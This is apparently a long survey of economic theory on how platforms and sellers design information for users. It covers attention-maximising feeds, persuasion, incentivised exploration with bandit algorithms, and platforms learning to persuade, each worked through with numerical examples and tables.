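Hébert and Zhong divide the messages in the platform's best plan into two types. *Decisive* messages make the user act at once. *Suspensive* messages leave her at least as uncertain as she was at the start, like the silence that undermined the user's hunch about the phone. If she starts with equal odds, she cannot become less certain, so her belief does not change until a decisive message arrives. Most of what she sees is irrelevant, and a few items are highly informative.

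A platform that charged money instead would offer a different feed, with the messages the user values most, because it could charge up to 0.24 for them. If it charged the full amount, she would again get no net benefit, but she would spend only about a quarter as much time on the feed, so less of her time would be wasted.

The platform does not need to commit across rounds here either, because it never promises the user more than the minimum needed to keep her. The exception is when a suspensive message makes her strictly more uncertain than she was at the start. Staying is then worth more to her than leaving, and an uncommitted platform would change its plan to take advantage of that.

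It also makes no difference whether the platform already knows the answer when it designs the feed. In ordinary persuasion, a sender's choice of policy can reveal what it knows, because a seller who knows that a product is good wants to prove it. But a platform that profits from attention never wants to prove anything quickly, because the user would leave. This is true whatever the answer is, so the platform's choice doesn't reveal it. Skimming doesn't help the user either, because she would still spend the time but get less of the information that justifies it.

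### What counts as engagement

The type of attention that earns the platform money also matters. Hébert and Zhong illustrate this with a teacher and a student who cares only about passing a test. If the teacher wants the student to learn as much as possible on any topic, the teacher does best by teaching only what is on the test, in more depth than the student would choose. If the teacher cares only about a topic outside the test, the student gets the test preparation he would have chosen, plus as much of the other topic as he is willing to sit through.

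A platform paid equally for all attention resembles the first teacher, and one paid to promote a sponsored topic resembles the second. The user keeps no surplus in either case, but only the first platform gives her a different answer to her own question. Hébert and Zhong (2026), in a later version of *Engagement Maximization*, state the general result that the platform's measure of engagement determines the direction and size of the bias in what it shows.

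### Limits that protect the user

The platform's power depends on its ability to shift a user's belief in one large jump. In Hébert and Zhong's example, once a user's belief reaches 73 percent, no further information is worth her time, even if she could design it herself. So the platform can get her to 92 percent only by moving her there directly from 50 percent.

If every message could move her belief only slightly, she would have to pass through 73 percent on the way, and she would stop there. With two states, the platform could then do no better than to give her exactly the information she would have chosen, and she would keep the full 0.24. A looser limit would partly protect her. If no message could move her belief by more than 10 percentage points, she could never end up more than 83 percent sure.

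This protection weakens when there are more than two states. The platform can then give the user information that doesn't bring her closer to a decision, so she keeps looking without reaching the point where she would stop. Such a limit also seems hard to impose on a real feed, where a single well-documented review can reasonably settle a question.

Each extra minute on the platform may burden a user more than the last, because she is growing tired of it or has to be somewhere else. Under some added symmetry assumptions, Hébert and Zhong find an equilibrium in which the platform responds by sending more frequent but less accurate messages over time. The user still remains indifferent between staying and leaving, and the users who wait longest make the least reliable choices.

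Without any attention constraint, the platform's best plan is to keep the chance of revealing the complete answer constant over time, as in the phone example. The user could then learn everything at once if the platform let her, so the platform causes all of the waiting.

### Wanting both a sale and an audience

Many platforms earn from purchases as well as from attention, and both draw on the same user surplus. In the single-encounter example, the seller's units are good one time in three. If each round of waiting reduces the buyer's payoff by 0.05, her surplus of 1/3 under truth-telling offsets 6.7 rounds. The seller's best one-shot policy doubles sales but leaves her no surplus, so she will not wait at all.

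A bad purchase lowers the user's payoff by 1, as much as 20 rounds of waiting do. If a sale earns the platform more than 20 rounds of adverts do, the platform should use the best one-shot policy immediately. If it earns less, the platform should tell the truth, but slowly.

The order in which news arrives matters too. Suppose now that half of all units are good, and compare two plans that last at most 13 rounds. In the first, the platform releases only bad news. Each round, the user has a 5 percent chance of learning that the unit is bad, in which case she leaves. If she hears nothing for 13 rounds, she is 97 percent sure that the unit is good and buys it. In the second, the platform releases only good news, at the same rate, and she leaves without buying if she hears nothing for 13 rounds.

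| News released | Average rounds | Chance of a sale | Average round in which sales happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news only | 9.7 | 51% | 13 |
| Good news only | 9.7 | 49% | 6.3 |

In both plans, each round's news is just valuable enough to justify the user's staying for that round. The plans hold her attention for equally long and produce a sale almost equally often, but users who eventually buy stay until the end under the bad-news plan and leave early under the good-news plan.

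Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong study this joint control of timing and action in general. If a sale becomes more valuable to the platform the longer the user stays, perhaps because she has also seen the accessories, the platform should release bad news early, so that a user who hears none eventually buys. If staying makes a sale less valuable relative to no sale, it should release good news early. Both results assume that each additional delay is worth less to the platform than the last. Under this assumption, the platform may also start with a period of reversals, like the leaks about the two phones, before releasing only one kind of news. As a sale becomes far more important than attention, the best plan approaches the one-shot policy.

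### A seller who needs the user to listen

In Che and colleagues' model, the sender wants only to make a sale, and both sides lose something with each moment spent on evidence. The sender does not commit to future tests but chooses at each moment what evidence to look for, and the buyer sees each test and its result.

A sender who is paid for attention wants to keep talking, but a seller wants to stop as soon as the buyer is willing to buy. Stopping then would leave the buyer no surplus to compensate her for listening, so persuasion can collapse completely. When the buyer expects little from the seller and is about to leave, the seller makes one last attempt to persuade her with as little evidence as possible. That attempt would not have been worth waiting for, so her low expectations are correct.

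Better equilibria also exist if listening takes little enough effort. Suppose the buyer expects plenty of evidence and refuses to buy until she is, say, 80 percent sure. If the seller stops early, she waits for it to resume instead of buying, because she still expects more evidence. The seller gains nothing by stopping early, so it keeps going, as she expected.

As the burden of listening approaches zero, Che and colleagues find equilibria close to every outcome between the best one-shot policy and full revelation. For the seller whose units are good one time in three, sales could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, or zero if persuasion collapses, and the theory does not predict which outcome will occur. By contrast, every best plan for a platform that profits from attention gives the user no net benefit.

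The evidence the seller looks for depends on how close she is to buying:

- When she is nearly convinced, it looks for conclusive proof that the unit is bad. If none turns up, her confidence grows until she buys.
- When she is very doubtful, it looks for rare good news that could win her over quickly. Her confidence falls while she waits, so the seller can only do this for so long.
- When she is somewhere in between and still far from buying, it may look for both kinds at once, in proportions that keep her belief steady until one of them arrives.

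The seller's ability to pause also matters. In a related model by Henry and Ottaviani, a firm seeking a regulator's approval cannot pause its research without abandoning the project. Che and colleagues point out that this lets the regulator insist on more evidence, and the only equilibrium is the one the regulator likes best. Many sellers on a platform can stop providing information for a week and then resume, so their customers cannot insist on more evidence in this way.

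### Habit, entertainment and rivals

In all of these models, the user stays because she expects to learn something worth her time. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of short-form video, points to habit as another reason. It describes infinite scrolling as a design that encourages unintentional, habitual use and often leaves people with regret. A habitual user might stay even when the continuation constraint fails, so a platform could hold her for more than 10 rounds and leave her worse off than if she had never started.

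Regret alone does not prove that users stayed out of habit. With a 1-in-10 chance of an answer each round, 35 percent of rational users wait more than 10 rounds and end up worse off than if they had guessed, because they took a fair gamble and lost. To tell habit from bad luck, a researcher would need to know whether users lose on average.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies users with an impulsive side and a reflective side, and lets the reflective side commit to a pattern of use that the platform can observe. This reverses the order of moves in Hébert and Zhong's model, where the platform sets its policy first. The difference could be large. Suppose the user choosing between two phones could commit to using only a platform that answers within one round. The platform would answer, because it would otherwise get none of her attention, and she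 would keep a surplus of 0.45. She would get none of this surplus if she couldn't stick to her rule.

Entertainment enters Hébert and Zhong's model only as a reduction in the cost of time. If the feed is amusing enough to cut the cost of a round from 0.05 to 0.025, the platform can use the same answer to keep the user for 20 rounds on average, and she still gains nothing overall. If the cost falls to zero, the model no longer explains when she leaves. Koh and Sanguanmoo also analyse users who value information for its own sake, which covers some of the pleasure of following a story.

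A rival platform would raise the payoff the user can get by leaving. If a competitor offers her a net payoff of 0.8, she will stay for at most 4 rounds on average, since 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. Competition between two identical platforms might reduce the wait to a single round, but only if she can tell in advance which of them answers sooner.

Finally, each of these models ends when the user makes her choice, while real users come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports from a platform's own records that users return sooner after longer sessions. The median time to return was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after sessions below that length. People who like a platform probably both stay longer and return sooner, so the figures do not show that holding someone for longer brings her back.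 They do suggest that a platform should care what a user thinks of her last session when she decides whether to start another. A model with only one decision cannot capture this.

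## Recommending untried options so that later users benefit

In most of the models so far, the sender has its information without having to gather it. A real platform often learns how good a restaurant or a route is only after someone has tried it, so it depends on its users for the information behind its later recommendations. Each user wants the option that looks best now, but the platform would like a few of them to try something else because all later users can benefit from the result.

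Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, introduced the standard model of this problem, which is called *incentivised exploration*. Users arrive one at a time, choose one of two options and do not return. Each option has a fixed value that is the same for every user and that nobody knows at first. The platform sees every choice and its result, and aims to maximise users' average payoff. It commits to a recommendation policy and sends each user a private recommendation. Each user knows the policy and her place in line, but not what earlier users chose or how their choices turned out.

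### Two options and a line of users

Suppose option A is worth 0.8 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so its average value is 0.6. Option B is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average value is 0.5. The first user chooses A because it has the higher average and the platform has no information about either option yet.

If the records are open, the second user sees what A was worth. If it was worth 0, she tries B. If it was worth 0.8, she chooses A, and so does everyone after her, so nobody learns whether B is better, which it is half of the time.

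Now suppose the platform keeps the result to itself. It tells the second user to try B whenever A was worth 0, and with probability q when A was worth 0.8. She obeys if

1/4 × (0.5 − 0) + 3/4 × q × (0.5 − 0.8) ≥ 0, that is, 0.125 ≥ 0.225q,

so q can be at most 5/9. The seller in the single encounter used good units to carry some bad ones. Here, the cases in which B really is the better bet carry some in which it is not.

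The third user can complete the exploration. The platform tells her to try B if it knows that B is better, or if A is worth 0.8 and nobody has tried B yet.

| Why the third user hears "try B" | Chance | Gain from choosing B | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 0 and B turned out to be worth 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| A is worth 0.8 and B turned out to be worth 1 | 5/24 | 0.2 | 0.042 |
| A is worth 0.8 and B is untried | 1/3 | −0.3 | −0.100 |

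The last column adds up to 0.067, so she obeys with something to spare. From the fourth user on, everyone gets the better option.

| User | Open records | Private recommendations | If the platform could give orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.725 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.725 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| Each later user | 0.725 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under private recommendations, the second and third users together get 0.18 less than under open records, and each later user gets 0.075 more. Private recommendations therefore give a higher total once there are at least six users. A platform that could give orders would send the first user to B, which would immediately show which option is better. Having to persuade users instead lowers the total by 0.23, regardless of how many users there are.

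### Who pays for the information

The second user gets 0.6, exactly what she would get without the platform, so like the buyer in the single encounter, she gains nothing from the recommendations. But what she gives up lets the platform make a discovery that benefits other users, rather than extra sales. The platform's interests match the average user's, and the conflict is between users who arrive early and those who arrive late.

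That conflict disappears if users have no idea where they are in line. Suppose there are T users, each thinks she is equally likely to be anywhere among them, and the platform sends the first one to B. A user who hears "try B" is either the first, or a later user for whom B is known to be worth 1. Her sum is

1/T × (0.5 − 0.6) + (T − 1)/T × 1/2 × (1 − 0.6),

which is positive even with two users, so the platform can do as well as if it gave orders. Kremer and colleagues also study drivers who know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. The less precisely users know their place, the better the platform can do, though users then have a reason to spend effort finding out.

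Real platforms may not have such benevolent aims. Kremer and colleagues argue that TripAdvisor comes close, because it earns money from advertising and so needs many visitors, whom good advice attracts. In the models of attention, however, a platform paid for time spent does best by leaving the user no surplus. Kremer and colleagues' other example is the navigation app Waze, whose president acknowledged that it sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route. Waze has to limit how often it does this, or drivers will stop using it.

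### Spreading the trials along the line

When A can take many values, the platform has to decide which user should try B at each value. Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy uses rising thresholds. The second user tries B if A's value turned out to be below a first threshold, the third tries it if the value was between the first and second thresholds, and so on. When A is poor, a user gives up the least by trying B, and B is most likely to be better. Running these trials first gives the platform more cases where it knows B is better, which it can mix with later trials when it recommends B.

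In their example, A is worth anything from −1 to 5 and B anything from −5 to 5, with all values equally likely. With open records, the second user tries B only if A is negative. With private recommendations, she tries it whenever A is below 1, because A then averages 0, the same as B. By the obedience condition, the third user can cover values up to about 2.5, and the sixth completes the range. (The paper gives 3.23 and the fourth user, but its calculation overlooks that B beats an A below 1 only half of the time.)

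Only a limited number of users have to explore, however many users there are in total, so the average loss per user shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of users. With few users, some trials are not worth making. In the A/B example, when A is worth 0.8, trying B lowers the explorer's expected reward by 0.3 and raises each later user's by 0.1, so the trial increases the total expected reward only if more than three users follow.

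All of this works only if A might turn out worse than expected. If A were certain to be worth 0.6, the second user would know that the platform had learned nothing in favor of B, and no policy could persuade her to try B.

### Hiding one trial among many good recommendations

Experiences at the same restaurant vary, so one visit does not show how good it is. Computer scientists call the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards a *multi-armed bandit*, after slot machines. A bandit algorithm has to balance *exploration*, trying options to learn about them, against *exploitation*, using the option that looks best. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) shows how to run such an algorithm through recommendations that users want to follow.

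The platform first collects enough experiences of A, the option users prefer at the outset. It then divides later users into groups of L. In each group it picks one user at random and recommends B to her, whatever the data show. Everyone else hears about whichever option looked best after the first stage. A user who is told to try B does not know whether she is the test case. If L is large enough, she probably is not, and B is worth trying. The condition is

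L ≥ 1 + (prior average of A − prior average of B) / (expected advantage of B, counting only cases in which the data favour B).

In the A/B example, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.1/0.125 = 1.8, so groups of two are enough. This is the 5/9 limit again, since 1/1.8 = 5/9. If users were 99 percent sure instead of 75 percent sure that A was worth 0.8, each group would need 60 people.

Some beliefs make exploration impossible. Suppose two hotels, A and B, share a beach, and users believe that A's quality is unrelated to the difference in quality between the two. No amount of experience with A could then make B look better, so nobody would have a reason to switch. Mansour and colleagues therefore require a positive chance that enough experience with A would make B look better. They show that their kind of scheme cannot work without this condition if users must strictly prefer to follow its recommendations.

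With m options and a gap of Δ between the best and the second best, the regret against everyone taking the best option is at most

c₁ + c₂ × min[(m/Δ) log T, √(mT log T)],

where c₂ is a fixed number and c₁ depends on users' prior. Apart from c₁, this is about as good as any bandit algorithm can do, even one whose users obey orders. Kremer and colleagues' method for varying experiences has regret of roughly T^(2/3), because it fixes its schedule of trials in advance instead of dropping poor options early. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 against 1,000.

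The same device works for almost any learning algorithm. The platform runs the algorithm only on the one randomly chosen user in each group and recommends the option that currently looks best to the rest, which multiplies the regret by a constant. The algorithm can have goals other than serving users, as long as each recommendation is worth following on average. Mansour and colleagues mention a vendor that favours expensive products, and a planner that wants to identify the worst products so that it can ban them.

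They describe this last property as a kind of fairness, because no user expects to do worse than she would by relying on her prior. They suggest that it might help recruit patients for medical trials, where researchers already withhold interim results to avoid biasing patients and doctors. A patient could still do better by seeing those results, just as the second user would with open records.

### What it costs to need consent

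The constant c₁ can be very large, and in some cases it grows exponentially with the number of options. In *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, Sellke and Slivkins (2020) study how large c₁ must be when users' beliefs about different options are independent.

"The Price of Incentivizing Exploration" studies Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The paper proves that users will follow the algorithm's recommendations once the platform has a fixed number of experiences of each option. In the A/B example, one experience of A is enough. If A is worth 0.8 and ties go to B, the algorithm tries B half of the time, just under the limit of 5/9. If all options look equally good at the outset, the algorithm needs no initial data.

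The need to give users incentives then slows learning only while the platform collects its first data. For common kinds of prior, the number of users this takes grows only moderately with the number of options but exponentially with how sure users are of their opinions. This exponential growth can occur when two options are very familiar, but not when there is only one familiar option among many new ones. Sellke and Slivkins speed up the collection by having the platform use the information it gains from each trial to justify the next.

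The platform could also pay users to try an option first. In the A/B example, a payment of 0.1 would get the first user to try B, which is less than the 0.23 lost by using persuasion. Kremer and colleagues find that a platform with a small budget should spend it all on the second user and not change the rest of its policy. But payments can distort what the platform learns. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) considers paid users who give overly favourable feedback, and Mansour and colleagues warn that discounts attract people who care more than most about price.

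### Why new products get too many recommendations

Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Incentives for Social Learning*, study a platform that recommends a single new product over time. If the product is good, the platform eventually receives conclusive evidence of this, and receives it sooner the more people have tried the product. The best policy is to recommend the product to a fraction of users until that evidence arrives, and to everyone afterward.

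Suppose a new series is good with probability 0.3, and viewers start it only if they think that chance is at least 1/2. At a time when there is a 4 percent chance that good news has already arrived, the probability that the series is good but unconfirmed is 0.26. If the platform recommends it to a share s of viewers without any news, they follow the recommendation if

0.04 × 1/2 ≥ s × (0.96 × 1/2 − 0.26),

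so s can be 1/11. By the time the chance of news has risen to 10 percent, s can be 1/5. Over-recommendation therefore starts low and increases. It stops when the platform has waited so long without news that it no longer thinks the series worth testing.

If there were no chance that good news had arrived, s would be zero and exploration could never begin. Exploration therefore needs an initial source of news, such as the platform's own research or a few enthusiasts who watch everything. Che and Hörner connect their results with inflated ratings. Because the platform in their model cares only about users, generous early recommendations are not in themselves a sign that a platform is working for the producers.

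### Users with different tastes

If users differ, the platform has to work out what one user's experience means for another. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two equally common types of user, two restaurants and two equally likely states of the world.

| | State 1: old restaurant | State 1: new restaurant | State 2: old restaurant | State 2: new restaurant |
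|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of user | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second type of user | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Everyone starts with the old restaurant, which is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for the new one. If the platform knows the first visitor's type, it can infer the state from her result and send the right people to the new restaurant, which raises the average payoff from 2.5 to 3. If it does not know her type, a result of 3 is equally likely in both states, so the platform learns nothing no matter how many people visit, and nobody ever tries the new restaurant.

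With only one type of user, the first result would again reveal the state. Diversity can therefore prevent exploration when tastes are hidden and the platform has to learn them from behaviour alone. When the platform can see users' tastes, Immorlica and colleagues prove that adding more types never reduces what it can explore and sometimes increases it. The same holds if users state their type only after the recommendation, in a survey for example, although learning then takes longer.

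### Users who can see the reviews

Private recommendations work only if users cannot look up what the platform knows. But a driver may have heard a traffic report, and a diner may have friends who ate at the restaurant last week. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) studies users with outside information that the platform cannot see.

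Suppose half of the users in the A/B example have secretly seen the record. If A is worth 0.8, those users will refuse to try B. The platform can still explore by recommending B until a user who has not seen the record accepts, which roughly doubles the wait. It could never explore if it were limited to advice that every user would follow. If every user sees the record, exploration fails as it does with open records.

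Chakarov and colleagues therefore drop the obedience assumption. They assume only that a user avoids an option if another is at least as good in every scenario she considers possible and better in at least one. She need not have a single prior or break ties in the platform's favour. Suppose A is certainly worth 1/2 and B is worth anything from 0 to 1, so the first user might choose either. If she chooses B, the platform tells the second user what it was worth. If she chooses A, the platform sends the second user a random number between 1/2 and 1. A second user who sees a number in this range knows that it is either B's true value, in which case B is better, or meaningless, in which case the options are equally good on average. Either way she has no reason to choose A, so she tries B even if the first user did not.

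Recommending untried options works only for some problems. If users disagree about which prior is right, sticking to one mediocre option forever can be a reasonable choice for all of them. A slight reluctance to switch can also keep users on a mediocre option. In one example, users who ignore small expected gains may all settle on an option worth about 1/2 and never try one that has an even chance of being worth 1.

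Users can also get outside information by doing their own research, but seeing what others chose may make them less willing to do it. In *Crowd Learning without Herding*, Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2018) find that the best policy then has to balance hiding and revealing information.

### Users who do not trust the platform

Even a platform that cares only about users has a credibility problem. If a million users will come after the second one, the platform would like her to try B every time A is worth 0.8, rather than five times in nine. At q = 1 her sum is 0.125 − 0.225 = −0.1, so she will ignore the recommendation if she suspects the platform of doing this. She has reason to suspect it because the platform cares about the later users, and she cannot check the rate from a single message.

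One way to encourage users to try new options is to show them real reviews, but not all of them. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the platform decides in advance which earlier users' reviews each user will see, so it cannot pick reviews to make an option look good. Each user also sees every review that influenced the users whose reviews she is reading, so she can take the reviews at face value without working out why earlier users chose as they did.

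Users may try option B because early reviews of option A happen to be bad. Suppose A satisfies 80 percent of users, and people switch to B only if the first two reviews of A are both bad. If all users see the same reviews, the chance of this is 4 percent, so B will probably never be tried. If the platform instead splits early users into 100 groups that each see only their own reviews, about four groups will try B, and the chance that at least one does is 98 percent. Later users see the reviews from all the groups.

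This simple version wastes trials because it explores just as much when the options are far apart in value as when they are close. Immorlica and colleagues add intermediate users who each see the reviews of several groups and explore further only if the options still look close. With enough of these levels, regret grows at the best possible rate, about √T. But the method works only if users' experiences of an option vary. In the original A/B example, every group would see that A is worth 0.8, and none would try B.

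In *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) keep plain recommendations but don't assume a shared prior, or any prior known to the platform. They start from *swap regret*, which measures, for each option, how much users would have gained by switching to another option in all the rounds where the platform recommended it. If this gain is close to zero, a user who could be in any of those rounds has almost nothing to gain by disobeying. An algorithm that keeps swap regret low over every long stretch of users therefore gives them a reason to follow its recommendations, whatever they believe about the options, within certain limits.

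Users must be unsure of their place in line, over a range well above √T, where T is the number of users (√T is 1,000 for a million users). They must also think that every option has a real chance of being the best and that values change slowly. Under these conditions, following the recommendations is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that a user could gain at most a little by disobeying. Ramalingam and colleagues consider the uncertainty about place a mild assumption, since a user may know the exact time without knowing how many people came before her. The assumption is less plausible on a site that displays a running count of its reviews.

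## When the platform or the user has to learn

A platform that recommends untried products has to find out how good they are. It may also not know how often its sellers' products are worth buying, how much risk its users accept, or what those users have read elsewhere. Each of these affects how many bad products it can recommend before users stop following its recommendations. Users also have to learn, because they rarely see the platform's signalling policy and often judge a recommendation by how earlier ones turned out.

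### A seller that does not know how many units are good

Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021) show in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* that a seller can persuade buyers while still estimating the share of good units, without a separate period of truth-telling first. The seller inspects every unit, including those it does not recommend, so its estimate improves whatever it tells the buyer. It needs only a safety margin for error in that estimate, which can shrink as the estimate improves.

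In the seller's problem, their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the share of good units from all the units seen so far.
2. Treat every share within a certain distance of the estimate as a candidate for the true one. After t units, the distance is proportional to 1/√t.
3. Among the policies that a buyer would obey whichever candidate was true, choose the one with the highest expected sales under the estimate.
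4. Inspect the next unit, send the recommendation and return to step 1.

The lowest candidate, L, limits how many bad units the seller can recommend, so the seller recommends every good unit and a share L/(1 − L) of the bad ones. The table is for a million rounds and an estimate that stays at the true value of 1/3. The margin is wide enough to keep the seller's chance of ever choosing a policy the buyer should disobey below one in 1,000.

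| Units seen | Lowest candidate | Share of bad units recommended | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Over the million rounds, this seller makes about 34,000 fewer sales than the 667,000 it could expect if it had known the share from the start.

In general, the algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than √(T log T). Zu and colleagues show that the loss from caution in any one round is at most proportional to the width of the margin. To prove this, they shift the optimal posteriors slightly towards a belief at which the recommended action is clearly best, then restore Bayes plausibility by sometimes revealing the state outright. The margin shrinks like 1/√t, and summing this over T rounds gives about 2√T. The logarithm comes from making the margin wide enough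 to be safe in every round.

The regret bound is larger if some state is very rare or if an action is best only within a narrow range of beliefs. Zu and colleagues use such narrow ranges to construct a problem with three states and five actions in which no algorithm that gives reliably persuasive advice can have regret below the order of √T. This remains true even if they relax the persuasiveness requirement considerably.

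The algorithm guarantees that a buyer who knew the true share would want to follow its recommendations. But in the model the buyer doesn't know the share either, and a buyer whose own estimate is pessimistic might still refuse. Zu and colleagues answer that users may be able to check recommendations afterwards, so a platform that wants to keep its reputation should meet the condition anyway.

A sender that cannot wait to learn can plan for the worst case. In Kosterina (2018), as Zu and colleagues describe it, the sender knows only a range that contains the receiver's prior and judges each policy by the least favourable prior in that range. If the buyer might believe that anything from a quarter to a third of units are good, the seller should recommend a third of the bad ones, which gives sales of 5/9. Dworczak and Pavan (2020) keep only the policies that do best in the worst case, then choose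 among them using the sender's best guess.

### A platform that does not know what users will accept

*No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (Feng, Tang and Xu, 2022) uses short-video feeds as its main example. The platform can judge a video's quality but does not know how much users mind a dull one. All users have the same tastes, and each cares only about the video in front of her. The platform sees whether she watches or skips it.

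Suppose the seller doesn't know how much the buyer loses on a bad unit. The buyer follows recommendations as long as the share of bad units the seller recommends stays below some limit, which the seller has to find. The seller loses the whole sale if it goes over the limit but very little if it stays just under, so it should approach the limit from below in small steps.

Feng and colleagues adapt a method from pricing research, where a shop that asks too much also loses the whole sale. The seller raises the share in equal steps until the buyer refuses. It then returns to the last share she accepted and starts again with much smaller steps, each equal to the square of the remaining uncertainty. If the true limit is 0.6, the search goes as follows.

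| Stage | Step | Highest share accepted | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 0.5977 | 0.6016 |
| 5 | 1/65,536 | 0.59999 | 0.60001 |

In each stage, the seller loses about one sale to a refusal, plus a fraction of a sale in the cautious steps. The fifth stage takes over 150 steps, but the seller loses almost nothing in each. A sixth stage would reduce the uncertainty to less than one part in four billion, so over a million rounds the seller loses about six sales to the search. The number of stages and the regret both grow like log log T. Feng and colleagues' policy needs further steps because the platform learns nothing about a message in rounds when it sends a different one.

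Repeatedly halving the range would lose about ten sales in the same example, so the improvement matters more in theory than in practice. The seller that loses 34,000 sales does far worse because it learns from random draws, which reveal the share of good units slowly, and because it must almost never give advice that a buyer should refuse. A seller that accepts a few refusals can find the buyer's limit directly. Feng and colleagues point out that not knowing users' priors is mathematically equivalent to not knowing their preferences, so a seller that does not know the share of good units can use the same search if buyers know it.

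The search depends on all users having the same sharp limit and not thinking ahead. A returning user could refuse a few acceptable offers to make the platform believe her limit is lower than it is.

With many kinds of video, the platform also has to learn which kinds users dislike least, because it should mix those in first. If it knows the order, the regret bound stays at log log T however many kinds there are. If it doesn't, Feng and colleagues' first method tries every order and drops the bad ones. Its regret has an extra factor of m × 2^(m−1) for m kinds, or 5,120 for ten. A second method avoids the exponential growth in m, but its regret grows like a power of log T.

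Real platforms use more labels than "recommended" and "not recommended", such as Amazon's "Top Picks" and "Best Sellers". With a single message and a known user, extra labels are unnecessary. Feng and colleagues prove that they do not help a learning platform much either, since no policy can improve on log log T, however many labels it uses.

### Users of several types

Users usually differ in their tastes. In the *online Bayesian persuasion* model that Castiglioni and colleagues introduced in 2020, each user belongs to one of several known types, but the platform doesn't know which type will arrive next. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (Turna, Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) describes two versions. With *full feedback*, the platform learns each user's type after she acts, while with *bandit feedback* it sees only her action. The types can arrive in any order, even the worst one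 for the platform, so the benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight.

Suppose some buyers lose 1 on a bad unit, as before, and cautious ones lose 2. A cautious buyer follows recommendations only if the seller recommends at most a quarter of the bad units. If it recommends exactly a quarter, all buyers follow its recommendations, and each buys with probability 1/2. If it recommends half of the bad units, only the less cautious buyers follow its recommendations, and each of them buys with probability 2/3. The seller sells more this way if they make up more than three quarters of all buyers.

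With bandit feedback, the seller learns nothing about this proportion while it recommends a quarter of the bad units, because both types respond the same way. It has to try the bolder policy and risk losing sales to find out. With full feedback, it learns the proportion under either policy.

Zu and colleagues report a regret of about √T for Castiglioni and colleagues' method, while Feng and colleagues put it at about T^(4/5). The first figure probably refers to full feedback and the second to bandit feedback. Computation is also an obstacle, because each message now has to specify an action for every type. With two actions and 20 types, there are over a million possible messages.

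A platform that enters one city after another may be able to reuse what it learned in earlier cities. Turna and colleagues study a series of learning problems and use the solutions to earlier ones as the starting point for the next. Their goal is a regret of about √(Vm) per problem, where m is the number of rounds and V is smaller when the problems are more alike. If V fell from 1 to 0.04, the regret would fall by four fifths. If the problems have nothing in common, the platform does about as well as if it had started afresh each time.

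Turna and colleagues also cover platforms that know neither users' payoffs nor how one page leads to the next. In that case, no algorithm with low regret can make every recommendation worth following, although the average harm from bad ones tends to zero. They conclude that users should follow the advice in the long run. But each user in the model is new and acts only once, so early users are exposed to bad recommendations while the platform learns and get none of the later benefit.

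### Users who read reviews the platform cannot see

Suppose again that buyers read outside reviews that are right 60 percent of the time. The seller has to know this figure to choose its best policy. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* shows how a platform can infer it from purchases alone.

The seller varies the share of bad units it recommends, which changes the buyer's belief about a unit's quality after a "buy" recommendation. It then compares how often she buys the good recommended units with how often she buys the bad ones.

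| Share of bad units recommended | Belief after "buy", before the review | Recommended good units bought | Recommended bad units bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 0.6 or more | 100% | 100% |
| Above 1/3, up to 3/4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| Above 3/4 | Below 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

Purchases of good units fall by 40 percentage points between the first row and the second because buyers who have read a bad review stop buying, so a good unit must have a 40 percent chance of getting a bad review. Purchases of bad units fall by 60 points, so their chance is 60 percent. The seller can find these jumps by repeatedly halving the range in which they must lie. Measuring them gives it all the information it needs about the review site, so it doesn't have to read any reviews.

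The same method works with more states and more kinds of review. With five states and ten kinds of review, users might respond in up to about 100,000 ways, depending on the belief the platform gives them. But at most ten boundaries, one for each kind of review, separate beliefs that lead to different responses, and a single line through the space of beliefs crosses all the boundaries that matter. The platform searches along that line, estimates the boundaries and commits to a policy with a safety margin.

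The regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, partly because purchase rates at extreme beliefs take a long time to measure. If the seller recommends hardly any bad units, it rarely sees how buyers respond to one. Computing the final policy also takes exponential time. The method assumes that reviews follow a fixed pattern. That assumption may fail on a site where the platform's recommendations determine who buys and therefore who writes reviews.

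| What the platform does not know | What it observes | Order of regret | For a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good units | True quality | √(T log T) | 3,700 |
| Preferences of identical users | Quality and users' actions | log log T | 3 |
| Which type of user comes next | Her type, or only her action | √T or T^(4/5) | 1,000 or 63,000 |
| Accuracy of outside reviews | Quality and users' actions | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |

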